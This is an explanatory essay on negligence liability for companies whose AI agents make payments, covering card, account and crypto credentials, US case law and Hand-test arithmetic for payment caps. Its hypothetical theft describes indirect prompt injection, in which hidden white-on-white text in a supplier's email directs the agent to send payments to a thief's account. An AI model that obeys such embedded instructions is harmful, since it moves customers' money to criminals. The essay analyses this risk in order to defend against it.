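# Duty of care in security for companies deploying AI agents that hold funds

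## How software agents come to hold money and how it is stolen

A company has a duty of care in security when the law requires it to take reasonable precautions against criminals who would harm other people through its premises or systems. Guests have sued hotels on this ground after burglaries, and shoppers have sued retailers after data breaches. Companies that let AI agents make payments now face the same kind of claim. An agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment interface. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. If one of the agent's tools can send money, a criminal who can influence the model's choices can steal that money, often without breaking into anything. The victims may then argue that the company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take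 reasonable care and so caused their loss.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of payments between agents, distinguishes the language model, which generates candidate actions, from the agent software, which executes them. The model writes an instruction, such as to pay $240 to a certain account, but never moves the money itself. The software runs the instruction through the payment tool and returns the result to the model as text, and the model then writes the next instruction. The distinction matters for blame because different companies often control the two parts. A model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains and supplies the model. The deployer, the company that puts the agent to work, decides what the agent can read, which tools it has and how much money it can reach.

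*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey on the security of agents in commerce, sorts agents that help with money into four levels. An advisory agent only makes recommendations. A supervised agent carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. A delegated agent makes a broad range of payments under a policy, and people review its work from time to time. A fully autonomous agent runs a portfolio or a financial operation given only high-level goals and constraints. Delegated and fully autonomous agents have payment authority, the technical power to move money without a person approving each payment.

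### Cards, company accounts and private keys

The most familiar way to let an agent pay is to store a card for it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on this model in November 2026 for its personal agents, called Dots. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card before each purchase and approves it with a check such as Face ID. The card network issues a payment token, a stand-in with its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. Meta's rival agent, Muse, also stops at the checkout. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports Meta's statement that the shopper must approve every purchase individually, even at stores already linked to the agent and with payment details on file.

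When a person must approve each purchase, the agent has no authority to pay on its own, and a thief has to deceive the person as well as the model. Some products already make approval optional. Robinhood (2026), the American broker, offers a virtual credit card with a spending limit for customers' agents, and lets each customer choose whether to approve each purchase. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. The payments company Stripe plans something similar for its Link wallet, which required approval of every request at launch, according to Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) thinks the whole market is moving this way, since an agent that needs approval for every purchase is little more than a faster checkout button.

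A stored login gives an agent broader access than a stored card. Dots browses, sends email and makes purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that since 2 December 2026 Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager. An agent that signs in to a bank's website this way could attempt anything the account holder can do there, and only the bank's own checks would stop it. Some institutions refuse this risk, and Constantin names Schwab and JPMorgan among the companies that block AI agents.

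Businesses more often give an agent a payment credential of its own. Mercury, a financial technology company, lets its customers issue cards that an agent can use without approval of individual transactions. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*, the company that issues the card sets the budget, the eligible merchants and the spending categories, the system declines anything outside those rules, and the agent cannot raise its own limit. Corpay, a business payments firm, lets agents generate virtual cards, and The Paypers' *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI driven payments* mentions procurement and travel booking among the tasks that agents are taking on. Stripe sells a similar service that lets marketplaces equip sellers' agents to pay suppliers. Such rules limit what a thief can take, but they do little against a fraudulent merchant in a permitted category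 who asks for a sum below the limit.

The money in a crypto wallet is an entry on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Whoever has the matching private key, a long secret number, can sign a transfer out of the wallet. The computers verify the signature and the balance but cannot check who ordered the transfer or why. Mao and colleagues write that in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, the model may control private keys directly or have delegated authority to sign. Grant (2026) reported in *Coinbase Unveils Agentic Wallets to Power Autonomous AI Spending and Investing* that in February 2026 the exchange Coinbase introduced wallets with which agents can pay, trade tokens and earn yield without constant human oversight. Base's *Wallet setup*, a guide for developers, explains that the private keys for Coinbase's wallet stay in Coinbase's infrastructure and that the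 user can order a transfer in plain words, such as telling the agent to send 10 USDC (tokens worth about one dollar each) to a named recipient. This arrangement protects the key from theft, but an agent can still send the signing service a well-formed order to pay a thief.

Trading bots combine these methods. A second Coinbase product connects a customer's own agent to the customer's exchange account, where it can trade and pay from an isolated portfolio or from the main account. At launch, Coinbase said exact rules on trade size and spending would come "soon". Bankr, a chat-based trading service that also figured in a theft involving the chatbot Grok, now uses that connection to trade crypto, stocks and futures for eligible customers, according to EconoTimes' *Bankr Brings Coinbase Portfolio Access and Trading Into Chat* (2026). Robinhood was more cautious and began with a separate account,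 where the agent can trade only shares and use only the money the customer deposits there. A thief can take money even from an agent that can only trade, for instance by inducing it to buy a nearly worthless token that the thief is selling.

### One theft from start to finish

A hypothetical travel company takes payment in advance and holds $1 million of its customers' money at any time. Its agent makes 5,000 payments a month to hotels, coach firms and guides, averaging $100 each and totaling $500,000. The agent reads suppliers' emails and web pages to find prices, invoices and booking changes. An employee would have to approve about 240 payments each working day to check them all, so the company has authorized the agent to make payments itself.

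A theft can begin with an email that appears to come from a hotel the company uses. The email contains an ordinary invoice and, in white letters on a white background, a paragraph telling the agent that the hotel has a new account and that it must send payment for all outstanding bookings there at once. The agent reads the email because reading such emails is its job. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the agent reads during its work, as here. *Before the music stops* (Ohanian and Fanning, 2026) gives a similar invented example, in which an agent looking for a hotel in Boston opens a corrupted web page and sends a large sum to an unknown digital wallet. Ohanian and Fanning both work for Mastercard, which has its own framework for agent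 payments to promote, but their account of the mechanism is standard.

The technique works because the model receives the company's instructions and the hotel's email as the same kind of text. An employee can usually distinguish the boss's orders from those in a stranger's letter, but a model has only a trained tendency to do so, which fails at rates that vary considerably with the model and the attack. When it fails, the model writes a payment instruction containing the thief's account number.

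Whether that instruction moves any money depends on the checks in between. Zhang and colleagues' survey divides a payment into discovery, authorisation, execution and accounting. The thief's paragraph enters during discovery, when the agent establishes what it has to pay, to whom and for what. In authorisation, the system compares the request with budgets, policies and approval rules. If the travel company's rules cover only the requester's identity and the amount, the request passes despite its false purpose, because it comes from the company's own agent, with genuine credentials and for a normal sum. The survey lists this kind of theft, "misuse under valid authorization", among the unsolved problems of agent payments.

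The payment provider, which may be a bank, card network, wallet service or exchange, handles the execution stage. It confirms that the credential is valid and the funds are available. It may also run fraud checks, which could flag a new payee or an unusual amount, but a $100 hotel bill is ordinary for a travel company. The money goes to an account the thief controls, and the thief moves it elsewhere. In the accounting stage, the company records a paid hotel bill. It may not discover the theft until the real hotel asks for payment.

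The same mistake by the model can cause a small loss or a ruinous one, depending on the limits the deployer has set. One redirected invoice costs $100 on average. A thief who diverts one payment in every hundred takes 50 payments, or $5,000, a month, and might go on for some time before anyone notices. If nothing caps the size of a transfer, a single instruction could empty the whole balance of $1 million, 10,000 times the average payment.

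### Whether the money can come back

If the travel company paid the false hotel by card, it has a fair chance of recovering the money. A cardholder can dispute a payment with the bank that issued the card. If the bank accepts the dispute, it reclaims the sum through the card network from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. This procedure, called a chargeback, works because everyone in the chain has agreed to it by contract. A thief who wants to receive card payments also needs a merchant account, and so has to get past a bank's identity checks and leave records. ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's existing protections for eligible disputes; Constantin gives a defective item as an example.

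A cardholder must request a chargeback before a deadline, and the bank may reject the claim. A successful chargeback moves the loss to the merchant, or to the merchant's bank if the merchant has disappeared. A payment that the cardholder approved, even under a deception, is harder to dispute than one made with a stolen card. Bank transfers are even harder to reverse than card payments. The sender's bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but this often fails once the thief has withdrawn it.

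A crypto transfer usually cannot be undone. Zhang and colleagues describe a blockchain as an append-only settlement layer without central intermediaries, which means that users can add entries but not erase them, and no bank or network operator can cancel one. The money can only be returned through a new transfer signed with the recipient's private key, which in a theft the thief holds. An exchange can freeze stolen tokens that arrive in an account it runs, and the issuers of some dollar-backed tokens can block particular wallets, but someone has to notice the theft and reach them before the thief moves the tokens again. Mao and colleagues complain that research on the security of language models often treats finance as one more application and ignores this irreversibility. A deployer therefore has to check a crypto transfer before it is made, whereas a check the next morning may still save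 money sent by card.

### Who might have to pay

The travel company's case involves the thief and up to five other parties. The company is the deployer. The model provider supplied the model that followed the hidden text, and the payment provider sent the money. The customers had paid for trips that the company may no longer be able to deliver. The payee, who received the money, may be the thief, an accomplice, or sometimes an innocent business whose account the thief used. The thief owes everyone their money back, but victims seldom find the thief, and the dispute is then among the other parties.

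One company can occupy several of these positions. OpenAI supplies the model inside Dots and also runs the agent, so it is both model provider and deployer. At Robinhood, the customer brings a third-party agent, and the broker only executes the agent's orders. Robinhood disclaims control over such agents, and its terms assign the customer "all risk" for the orders they place. The travel company's customers, by contrast, never chose the agent and may not know that it exists.

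An agent can also waste money with no thief involved. In Wagman's example it plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget and books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. She lists the parties on whom such a loss could fall: a user whose instruction was unclear, the company behind the model that misunderstood it, the merchant, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment provider. No rule, she writes, now decides among them. Her claim concerns mistakes made within an agent's spending authority. Theft is a somewhat better-charted matter, because payment law and contracts already settle part of it. Where they leave a gap, the customer's main recourse in US law is often a claim for negligence, which has four elements:

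- **Duty:** the defendant owed the claimant an obligation to take reasonable care against this kind of harm.
- **Breach:** the defendant's conduct fell below the care that a reasonable company would have taken in the same circumstances.
- **Causation:** the loss would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two is close enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible.
- **Damage:** the claimant suffered a loss of a kind for which the law of negligence allows compensation.

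## To whom a company owes care

Duty comes first among these elements because a company that owed the claimant no care wins the case however careless it was. The law imposes this duty without anyone's agreement, but only towards certain people and for certain kinds of harm. American judges often decide at the start of a lawsuit whether the duty exists. They assume the claimant's allegations are true and ask whether they could support a claim. The answer must be yes before the case moves on to whether the company was in fact careless.

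The travel company whose agent paid a false hotel has other obligations. Its contract with each customer obliges it to deliver the trip. A customer whose trip falls through can sue on that promise without proving carelessness, but only against the company that made it and only within the contract's terms. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a lawyer who looks after a client's money, has a more demanding duty to put the client's interests first, whereas a company selling holidays may pursue its own profit. Regulators also set and enforce requirements. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair business practices, and some federal courts have applied it to poor data security. Private citizens cannot sue under it, as the Oregon Court of Appeals noted in *Eldred v. Oregon Anesthesiology Group* (2026).

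### Financial loss and other people's crimes

The economic loss rule is one of two obstacles for a customer who sues for negligence after a theft. It limits negligence claims for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. If a careless captain steers a ship into a bridge, the bridge's owner can claim the cost of repairs, but shops that lose trade during the repairs usually cannot claim their lost sales. Judges give two main reasons for the rule. The first is that financial losses spread from one person to the next, so one careless act could lead to an unlimited number of claims. The second is that people who have a contract can agree in advance how to divide the risks between them, and a negligence claim might upset that agreement. States weigh these reasons differently, so their versions of the rule differ.

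The other obstacle is the courts' reluctance to hold anyone liable for a third party's crime. A passer-by has no duty to stop a robbery, and a company is not liable for a theft just because it could have prevented it. But the exceptions matter more here. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, recognizes a duty when the defendant has a special responsibility towards the victim, or when its own act has exposed the victim to a high and recognizable risk of crime. One of its examples is property in the defendant's control that offers thieves a "peculiar temptation or opportunity".

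### What courts decided after data breaches

Courts have dealt with both obstacles most often in suits over stolen personal data. The best-known decision in favor of the victims is the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). UPMC, a Pittsburgh medical center, required its staff to supply personal information as a condition of employment. Criminals stole the names, Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former employees and used them to file fraudulent tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC had stored the data on an internet-connected system without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. Two lower courts dismissed the claim. The trial judge feared "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits" and saw no accepted standard for judging a company's data security.

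The Supreme Court disagreed. It applied the existing duty of anyone who acts to take reasonable care not to expose others to an unreasonable risk arising from that act, and held that UPMC had acted by collecting and storing the data. The thieves' crime did not excuse UPMC, because a company that leaves such data poorly protected should realize that criminals may take advantage. The court also held that the economic loss rule restricts claimants to suing on a contract only when the duty exists solely because of that contract. UPMC's duty to store data carefully did not depend on any promise to its staff, so their claim could proceed even if their loss was purely financial. The employees could now try to prove that UPMC had been careless, which the court had not decided.

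The same reasoning would cover the travel company, which chose to take payment in advance and then let software that reads strangers' emails make payments. A court that followed *Dittman* would not need a special law for AI agents to find that the company owed its customers care.

In Oregon the customers would probably lose. Parke Eldred was a patient of an anesthesiology practice when hackers exploited a vulnerability in another company's firewall and reached his records and those of at least 750,000 other patients. He alleged that intruders had used his debit account details to make fraudulent purchases. In February 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of his claim. It held that a claimant with a purely financial loss must identify a duty beyond the ordinary one of reasonable care. Such a duty can arise where one person authorizes another to exercise independent judgment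 on their behalf and in their interests. A patient does not have that relationship with a clinic with respect to the patient's bank account. It made no difference that the harm was foreseeable, and the data security statutes Eldred cited set standards of conduct but did not create the special relationship he needed.

The Pennsylvania and Oregon courts therefore disagree about whether the ordinary duty of care is enough to overcome the economic loss rule. *Eldred*, the Oregon case, is the weaker authority. It comes from an intermediate court, and Eldred had accepted that the main precedent against him, from 2010, was correct, so the judges had no reason to reconsider it. Oregon's Supreme Court had affirmed the result of that earlier case in 2012, but on another ground, leaving the question of duty open.

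Georgia has moved towards the Pennsylvania view, though with a limit. In *Georgia Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), the Georgia Supreme Court disapproved the idea of a general duty "to all the world" not to subject others to unreasonable risk. The state's labor department had mistakenly sent people's personal information to 1,000 recipients, according to JD Supra's *Georgia Supreme Court*. In October 2025, however, the Georgia Court of Appeals revived a suit against Urology of Greater Atlanta over a data breach that affected more than 79,000 patients and employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Atlanta Urology Practice Data Breach Suit Gets Revived on Appeal* (2025). The judges found a duty because the theft was foreseeable and reasonable measures could have prevented it. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) describes the decision as the first by a Georgia appellate court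 to recognize such a duty, but notes that it gives no guidance on which security measures would satisfy the duty.

These claims are harder to win in Illinois. According to a LexBlog post about defending such suits, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Illinois Supreme Court had not recognized an independent duty to safeguard personal information. The post overstates the holding by treating the matter as settled, since a federal court's reading of state law does not bind the state's own courts. Even so, the same theft can support a negligence claim in one state but not in a neighboring one.

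### Whether money makes the duty clearer than data

The argument that a company that must guard its customers' data must also guard their money has several sound premises. The company created the risk by its own act, as UPMC did, and a deployer goes further than UPMC when it gives software the power to send the money away. Theft of money is also more obviously foreseeable, because a criminal can spend a stolen balance at once but has to sell stolen data or commit a further fraud to profit from it. This makes a balance a good example of the Restatement's "peculiar temptation".

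The loss is also easier to see. Many data breach victims can show only that someone might misuse their information later, and Oregon's Supreme Court rejected the 2012 claim for that reason. A customer whose account has been emptied has already lost money, even if the cause remains to be proved. Liability is easier to limit too, because the stolen balances cannot exceed the $1 million the travel company holds, whereas fraud with a stolen identity can go on for years. These customers can therefore answer the fear of unlimited claims better than data breach victims can. That might not persuade Oregon's judges, who told Eldred that the number of claimants and the amount of damages had no effect on the rule.

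Another premise is that the customer relied on the company's judgment, and whether that is true depends on the business. Someone who deposits tokens with a trading service so that its agent can choose the trades has asked the service to exercise independent judgment on their behalf. That is close to the relationship the Oregon court found missing between patient and clinic. The travel company's customers have a weaker case. They bought a trip, and their money became the company's when they paid, unless a law or the contract requires the company to hold it in trust. If a thief takes that money, the customers usually lose the trip rather than money of their own.

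The argument is weakest where it needs a duty that doesn't depend on a contract. An employer may hold data that the employment contract hardly mentions, but people seldom hand over money without terms that assign the risk. *Singh v. Illusory Systems, Inc* (2024) shows how much those terms can matter. Illusory developed the Nomad Bridge, a service for moving tokens between blockchains. A routine update in June 2022 introduced a flaw, and in August thieves and copycats drained $186 million. Mannu Singh, an investor, alleged that he lost $172,000, and the blockchain company Iagon put its loss at about $4.2 million. They argued that whoever controls users' money has a "legal and moral duty" to keep it intact, regardless of the contract.

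Laura Hatcher, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware applying Utah law, dismissed the negligence claims. She held that contracts between Illusory and the claimants already covered the risk of theft, and that possession of the tokens did not by itself create a separate duty. But Singh did not respond to the terms of use, and neither he nor Iagon claimed to lack the sophistication to allocate risk by contract. Utah courts have found an independent duty where one side has far more skill and knowledge than the other. An ordinary holidaymaker, who could not have negotiated the travel company's terms or judged the security of its agent, could make that argument more strongly than a crypto investor.

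When an agent holds money, nearly all of the factual premises for a duty of care are therefore stronger, but the legal premise is weaker. Compared with a data breach, the duty is clearer when an inexperienced customer relies on the deployer's judgment, and less clear when two commercial parties have a detailed contract.

Some claimants may try to avoid the economic loss rule by describing their loss as property damage. Mass. Lawyers Weekly's *Negligence* (2026) reports a case in which a design company lost its data to a ransomware attack until it paid the ransom. A Massachusetts trial judge ruled that the complete loss of data was tangible enough to count as property damage. A customer whose tokens have disappeared from a wallet could argue by analogy that this is property damage too. But the ruling does not bind other courts, and Hatcher treated the tokens stolen from the Nomad Bridge as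 an economic loss.

### How far terms of service can exclude the duty

A contract can defeat a negligence claim in two ways. In states such as Utah, the claimant may be limited to contract law if the contract covers the subject of the dispute. The contract may also contain an exclusion clause, in which the customer agrees in advance not to hold the company liable. Singh, for example, had accepted terms under which he used the bridge at his "sole risk" and could not recover for hacks by third parties. A court that follows *Dittman* might accept that a duty exists independently of the contract and still enforce a clause that excludes liability for breaching that duty.

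Variant's *Liability Considerations for Agent Developers in Crypto* (2025) advises developers to cap their liability, disclaim warranties and have users accept a list of foreseeable risks. Variant invests in companies that combine crypto and AI, so its advice favors them, but it acknowledges that users must have notice of the terms and agree to them. This is harder to arrange for an agent that people summon by tagging it on a social network, because it may not have a "buy" button beside which to place a link, as a website does. Variant suggests that the agent send a link and ask for agreement before it does anything else.

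Crypto custodians also use their terms to pass the risk of stolen credentials to customers, much as some banks are now doing with losses caused by agents. *Crypto 'Insurance' Might Not Protect Customers From Theft* (Carr, 2026) describes Matthew Allan, who lost nearly $100,000 in Bitcoin from his Coinbase account despite paying for a subscription that promised up to $1 million of account protection. Allan sued after Coinbase replied that customers are responsible for any activity on their accounts, even after someone compromises their devices or credentials, and that he had not turned on the security settings the protection required.

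An exclusion clause generally binds only those who agreed to it, and it seldom protects a company that lied. In *Singh*, Iagon alleged that an Illusory employee had promised that monitoring programs called "Watchers" would stop fraudulent transactions, even though the company had not yet put that feature into operation. Hatcher dismissed the negligence claims but let this fraud claim continue. A deployer runs the same risk if it advertises safeguards that its agent lacks. Under UK law, a standard term that excludes liability for negligently causing financial loss binds another business only if the term is reasonable, and a consumer only if it is fair.

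In the United States, the most important limit is that many states refuse to enforce clauses that exclude liability for gross negligence, which Utah's Supreme Court defines as "the failure to observe even slight care". A customer can sensibly accept the risk of ordinary mistakes in return for a lower price, but hardly anyone would knowingly agree to complete indifference. A company that could exclude liability even for indifference would have little legal reason to take precautions. The license that bound Iagon made an exception for grossly negligent acts where the law required one, but this did not help Iagon because its complaint alleged only ordinary negligence.

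An investor named Maini did better against Coinbase in a private arbitration after a cyberattack. InvestmentNews' *Coinbase on hook for $618,000 to investor who lost cryptocurrency after cyber-attack* reports that the award included $330,000 for the tokens, $150,000 for the loss of their use, $96,000 for lawyers' fees and $42,000 for costs. According to MDF Law's *Coinbase Ordered to Pay $618,000 After Cyberattack Linked to Data Breach*, the arbitrator found gross negligence under California law and held that a custodian of customers' assets must investigate suspicious losses. An arbitration award sets no precedent, but this one suggests that a deployer's conduct after a theft, including whether it investigates what its agent did, can affect how a tribunal judges its overall care.

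### Shareholders, insurers, suppliers and strangers

When an agent loses the company's own money, the shareholders are poorer, but the legal claim usually belongs to the company. Shareholders can sue the directors on the company's behalf for breaching their fiduciary duties. These suits are hard to win in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, because directors are liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly ignoring warnings. Carelessly giving an agent too much authority would not normally be enough to make them liable.

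An insurer that compensates a victim can take over the victim's claim, a process called subrogation, but it gets no better rights than the victim had. A travel insurer that refunds a customer would face the same terms of service as the customer. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Dismisses Insurers' Subrogation Action Against Software Provider Over Ransomware Payouts* reports on insurers that had paid their clients' costs after a ransomware attack on Blackbaud, a software company. In 2024 a court dismissed the insurers' contract and negligence claims, calling the allegations "vague and conclusory".

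The real hotel has less need to rely on a duty of care. A payment to a thief does not normally settle a debt to someone else, so the hotel can demand its money under the contract whether or not the travel company was careless. This may change if the thief wrote from the hotel's hacked mailbox, since the company can then argue that the hotel's poor security caused the mistake.

Strangers have the weakest claim to a company's care. Suppose a thief tricks a trading agent into buying large amounts of a worthless token. The price rises, other people buy, and they lose their money when the thief sells. These buyers have no contract with the deployer, and the Georgia Supreme Court has rejected a duty to the whole world. The Second Circuit reached a similar result in *Q3 Investments Recovery Vehicle, LLC v. United States Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026). More than 150 people had put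 $33 million into a sham crypto trading club, whose promoters moved the money through an account at Signature Bank. InvestmentNews' *Court frees Signature Bank from liability in $33M crypto Ponzi scheme* (2026) explains that the court found banks have no duty to protect non-customers from a customer's fraud, with an exception for fiduciary accounts. The comparison with a deployer is imperfect because the bank only carried out its customer's orders, while a deployer runs the software that makes the harmful purchase.

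Variant expects negligence claims to become easier as agents hire other agents, because the person who loses money will often have no contract with the developer whose software failed. That is plausible in Pennsylvania. In Utah, when there is no contract, another branch of the economic loss rule applies, which requires the claimant to show physical damage to property or bodily injury. Hatcher relied on that branch as an alternative ground for dismissing the negligence claims against the companies other than Illusory that held keys to the Nomad Bridge.

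### Answering for those who act on one's behalf

Legal scholars have looked for a firmer basis for deployers' duties in agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, set out three ways in which a principal, the person or company that delegates a task, may become liable:

- **Negligent selection:** the principal did not take reasonable care in choosing who would do the work.
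- **Negligent supervision:** the principal did not take reasonable care to train, monitor or control them.
- **Vicarious liability:** an employee did wrong within the scope of the job, and the employer is liable even if its own conduct was careful.

On this argument, the travel company should answer for the foreseeable consequences because it chose to act through an agent, benefits from the agent's work and can limit the agent's powers. If a clerk had carelessly paid the false hotel, the company could not have avoided responsibility by blaming the clerk, and customers should not lose that protection just because the company has replaced the clerk with software.

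The analogy between an AI agent and a human agent or employee is incomplete. An agency relationship requires both sides to agree, and Gabison and Xian note that a language model cannot genuinely agree. Vicarious liability also requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, which software cannot commit because it has no legal duties. Holding a company responsible for how it selects and supervises its AI agent avoids this problem because both concern the company's own conduct. Gabison and Xian also discuss the case for treating AI failures as product defects and making providers pay, because users may be unable to detect or fix them. For increasingly autonomous agents, though, they think negligence combined with vicarious liability may fit better.

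Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more confident in existing law. He argues that the unpredictability of AI doesn't call for a new system of liability and that targeted changes would be enough. He compares the difficulty of proving what caused a loss to that in medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain whether treatment would have helped. He also distinguishes people who choose to rely on an AI system from those who encounter it unknowingly, such as a hospital patient. A Robinhood customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account is like those who choose to rely on AI. The travel company's customers are more like the patient, which strengthens their claim to the company's care.

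Agency law deals well with a company's excuse that the model made the decision, but the economic loss rule still applies. Negligent selection and supervision are forms of negligence, so in Oregon a customer who could not sue the company over a deceived clerk would have no better claim over a deceived AI agent.

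## What makes security reasonable

A customer who shows that a deployer owed a duty of care must then prove that the deployer breached it. The theft alone does not prove a breach, since no company can afford precautions that would stop every thief. American juries usually hear only a general instruction to consider what a reasonable person or company would have done. Judges and lawyers also use a more exact method, which compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would probably have prevented.

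### The Hand test

Judge Learned Hand put this comparison into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a dispute over a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier soon after two men from a tug readjusted its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The attendant employed by the barge's owner, the Conners Company, had gone ashore 21 hours before the accident and later invented a story to explain his absence.

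Conners wanted compensation from the tug's owner and from the company that had chartered the tug, so the court had to decide whether Conners had been careless too. Hand used three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < PL

The product PL is the expected loss. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100, so a company should be willing to spend up to $100 to remove the risk.

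Hand used the algebra only to make the idea clearer and put no figures into it. He noted that the danger is greater when a storm threatens or the harbor is crowded. He weighed this against the attendant's need to go ashore at times, since "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". He concluded that Conners should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and left open whether it needed anyone there at night. Conners bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

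Day and night attendance were separate questions because each had its own cost and its own benefit. The same is true of any precaution. Most precautions reduce a risk without ending it, and most companies already have some in place. The right comparison is therefore between the cost of one added precaution and the expected loss that this precaution would remove:

B < P₀L₀ − P₁L₁

Here P₀ and L₀ are the probability and size of the loss with the company's existing precautions, and P₁ and L₁ are the probability and size after the company adds the new one. If a court compared the total cost of all precautions with the total expected loss, it could overlook the waste in an expensive measure because a cheap one was effective, or find the cheap one unjustified because the expensive one raised the total cost.

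### A cap on payments to new payees

The travel company from the earlier example holds $1 million of its customers' money, and its agent can send all of it. Assume a 4% chance each year that a thief takes the whole balance, and assume that the company could not replace the money, so the customers would bear the loss. Their expected loss is $40,000 a year.

The company could cap the agent's payments to new payees at $5,000 a day. If its employees notice a theft within two days, the thief gets at most $10,000, and the expected loss falls to 4% of that sum, or $400. The cap therefore saves $39,600 a year. Suppose it costs $15,000 a year, partly for software and partly because some genuine new hotels have to wait for their money. Because the cap costs less than it saves, a company that omits it fails the Hand test.

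The company could also have an employee check every payment. The agent makes 60,000 payments a year, so at a minute each the checks would take 1,000 hours and cost $40,000 at $40 an hour. Without a cap, the checks would just break even, provided that the employee caught every fraud. With a cap already in place, they would save at most the remaining $400 of expected loss. A claimant could fairly criticize the company for having no cap, but not for failing to add the checks to it. The cap and the checks together would cost $55,000, which is more than the whole expected loss, so a company that considered them only as a package might wrongly conclude that it needed neither.

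The company's existing precautions can also make the cap unnecessary. Suppose an employee already phones every new payee before the first payment, and these calls stop nine thefts in ten. The expected loss is then $4,000, and the cap could save only $3,960 of it. A deployer can therefore defend not having a cap by proving that another of its precautions already prevented most of the losses a cap would prevent.

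The 4% is only an assumption, and a claimant would need evidence of how often attacks on comparable agents succeed. The claimant does not need a precise figure, however, because the verdict on a $15,000 cap stays the same over a wide range:

| Yearly chance of losing the balance | Expected loss without the cap | Expected loss with the cap | Yearly saving | Must the company add the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
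| 1% | $10,000 | $100 | $9,900 | No |
| 2% | $20,000 | $200 | $19,800 | Yes |
| 4% | $40,000 | $400 | $39,600 | Yes |
| 10% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $99,000 | Yes |

The cap saves more than it costs if the yearly chance of a theft is above about 1.5%, or one theft of the whole balance every 66 years. A court would only have to decide whether the chance was clearly above 1.5%, not choose between 4% and 10%. The speed of detection matters less. Even if the theft went unnoticed for 100 days and the thief could take $500,000, the cap would still save $20,000 a year. Checking every payment on top of the cap would not be justified even if a theft were certain each year, because the checks would save at most $10,000.

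A thief who diverts one payment in every hundred would take only about $170 a day and never reach the cap, but would have $60,000 after a year. Checking every payment would be worth its $40,000 cost only if the chance of such a theft going unnoticed all year were at least two in three. Comparing suppliers' statements with the company's records each month would take far less time and limit the loss to roughly $5,000.

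The formula suits stolen money better than it suits most accidents, because the loss is already in dollars and nobody has to put a value on pain or a life. But the probability is hard to estimate, because agents have held money for only a short time. Reasonable estimates for a particular company might range from well below 1.5% to well above it. In that case, the formula shows what the two sides disagree about but does not settle the dispute.

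### When the whole industry does without

A deployer might reply that its competitors have no cap either. Hand had rejected that defense 15 years before the barge case, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 the *Hooper* and another tug, the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of them off New Jersey. Four other tows had sheltered behind the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of the weather bureau's morning radio forecast, and the evening forecast was worse. The masters of the two tugs heard neither forecast, because their private radio sets were out of order and the tugs' owner had not supplied any.

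In *The T.J. Hooper*, only one towing line had equipped its tugs with radios, although an adequate set cost little and was reasonably reliable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". A company can therefore cite common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defense.

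Hand's ruling was narrower than these famous sentences. He found no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not, so he did not have to condemn a practice that everyone followed. He also held the tugs unseaworthy, a concept of maritime law, and did not use the word negligence. Later judges have nevertheless applied his reasoning to negligence, sometimes boldly. In 1974 Washington's highest court held ophthalmologists negligent for not routinely testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession's standard practice did not require it. A federal appeals court was more cautious in 1996, writing that judges should have good reason before finding that a whole trade has lagged.

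Payment limits for agents are now in a similar position to radios for tugs in 1928. A company that gives its agent one of Mercury's budget-limited cards shows its competitors that a limit is available and affordable. If the limit comes with the card and costs only $500 a year to administer, the travel company would have to use it even if the yearly chance of losing the balance were just 0.06%. A deployer that gives its agent unlimited access to the same sum is much like the tugs' owner, who left it to the crew to provide radios.

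The comparison helps claimants less when a precaution is very new. Gales were a familiar danger by 1928, and a radio was an obvious way to avoid missing a forecast. A court may hesitate to call deployers careless for lacking a tool that went on sale a few months before the theft.

### The Wyndham case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought cases over poor data security since 2005, using its power to stop unfair business practices. Most ended in settlements, so judges have seldom discussed what the law requires. An important exception is *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), in which Judge Thomas Ambro wrote the opinion for the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court.

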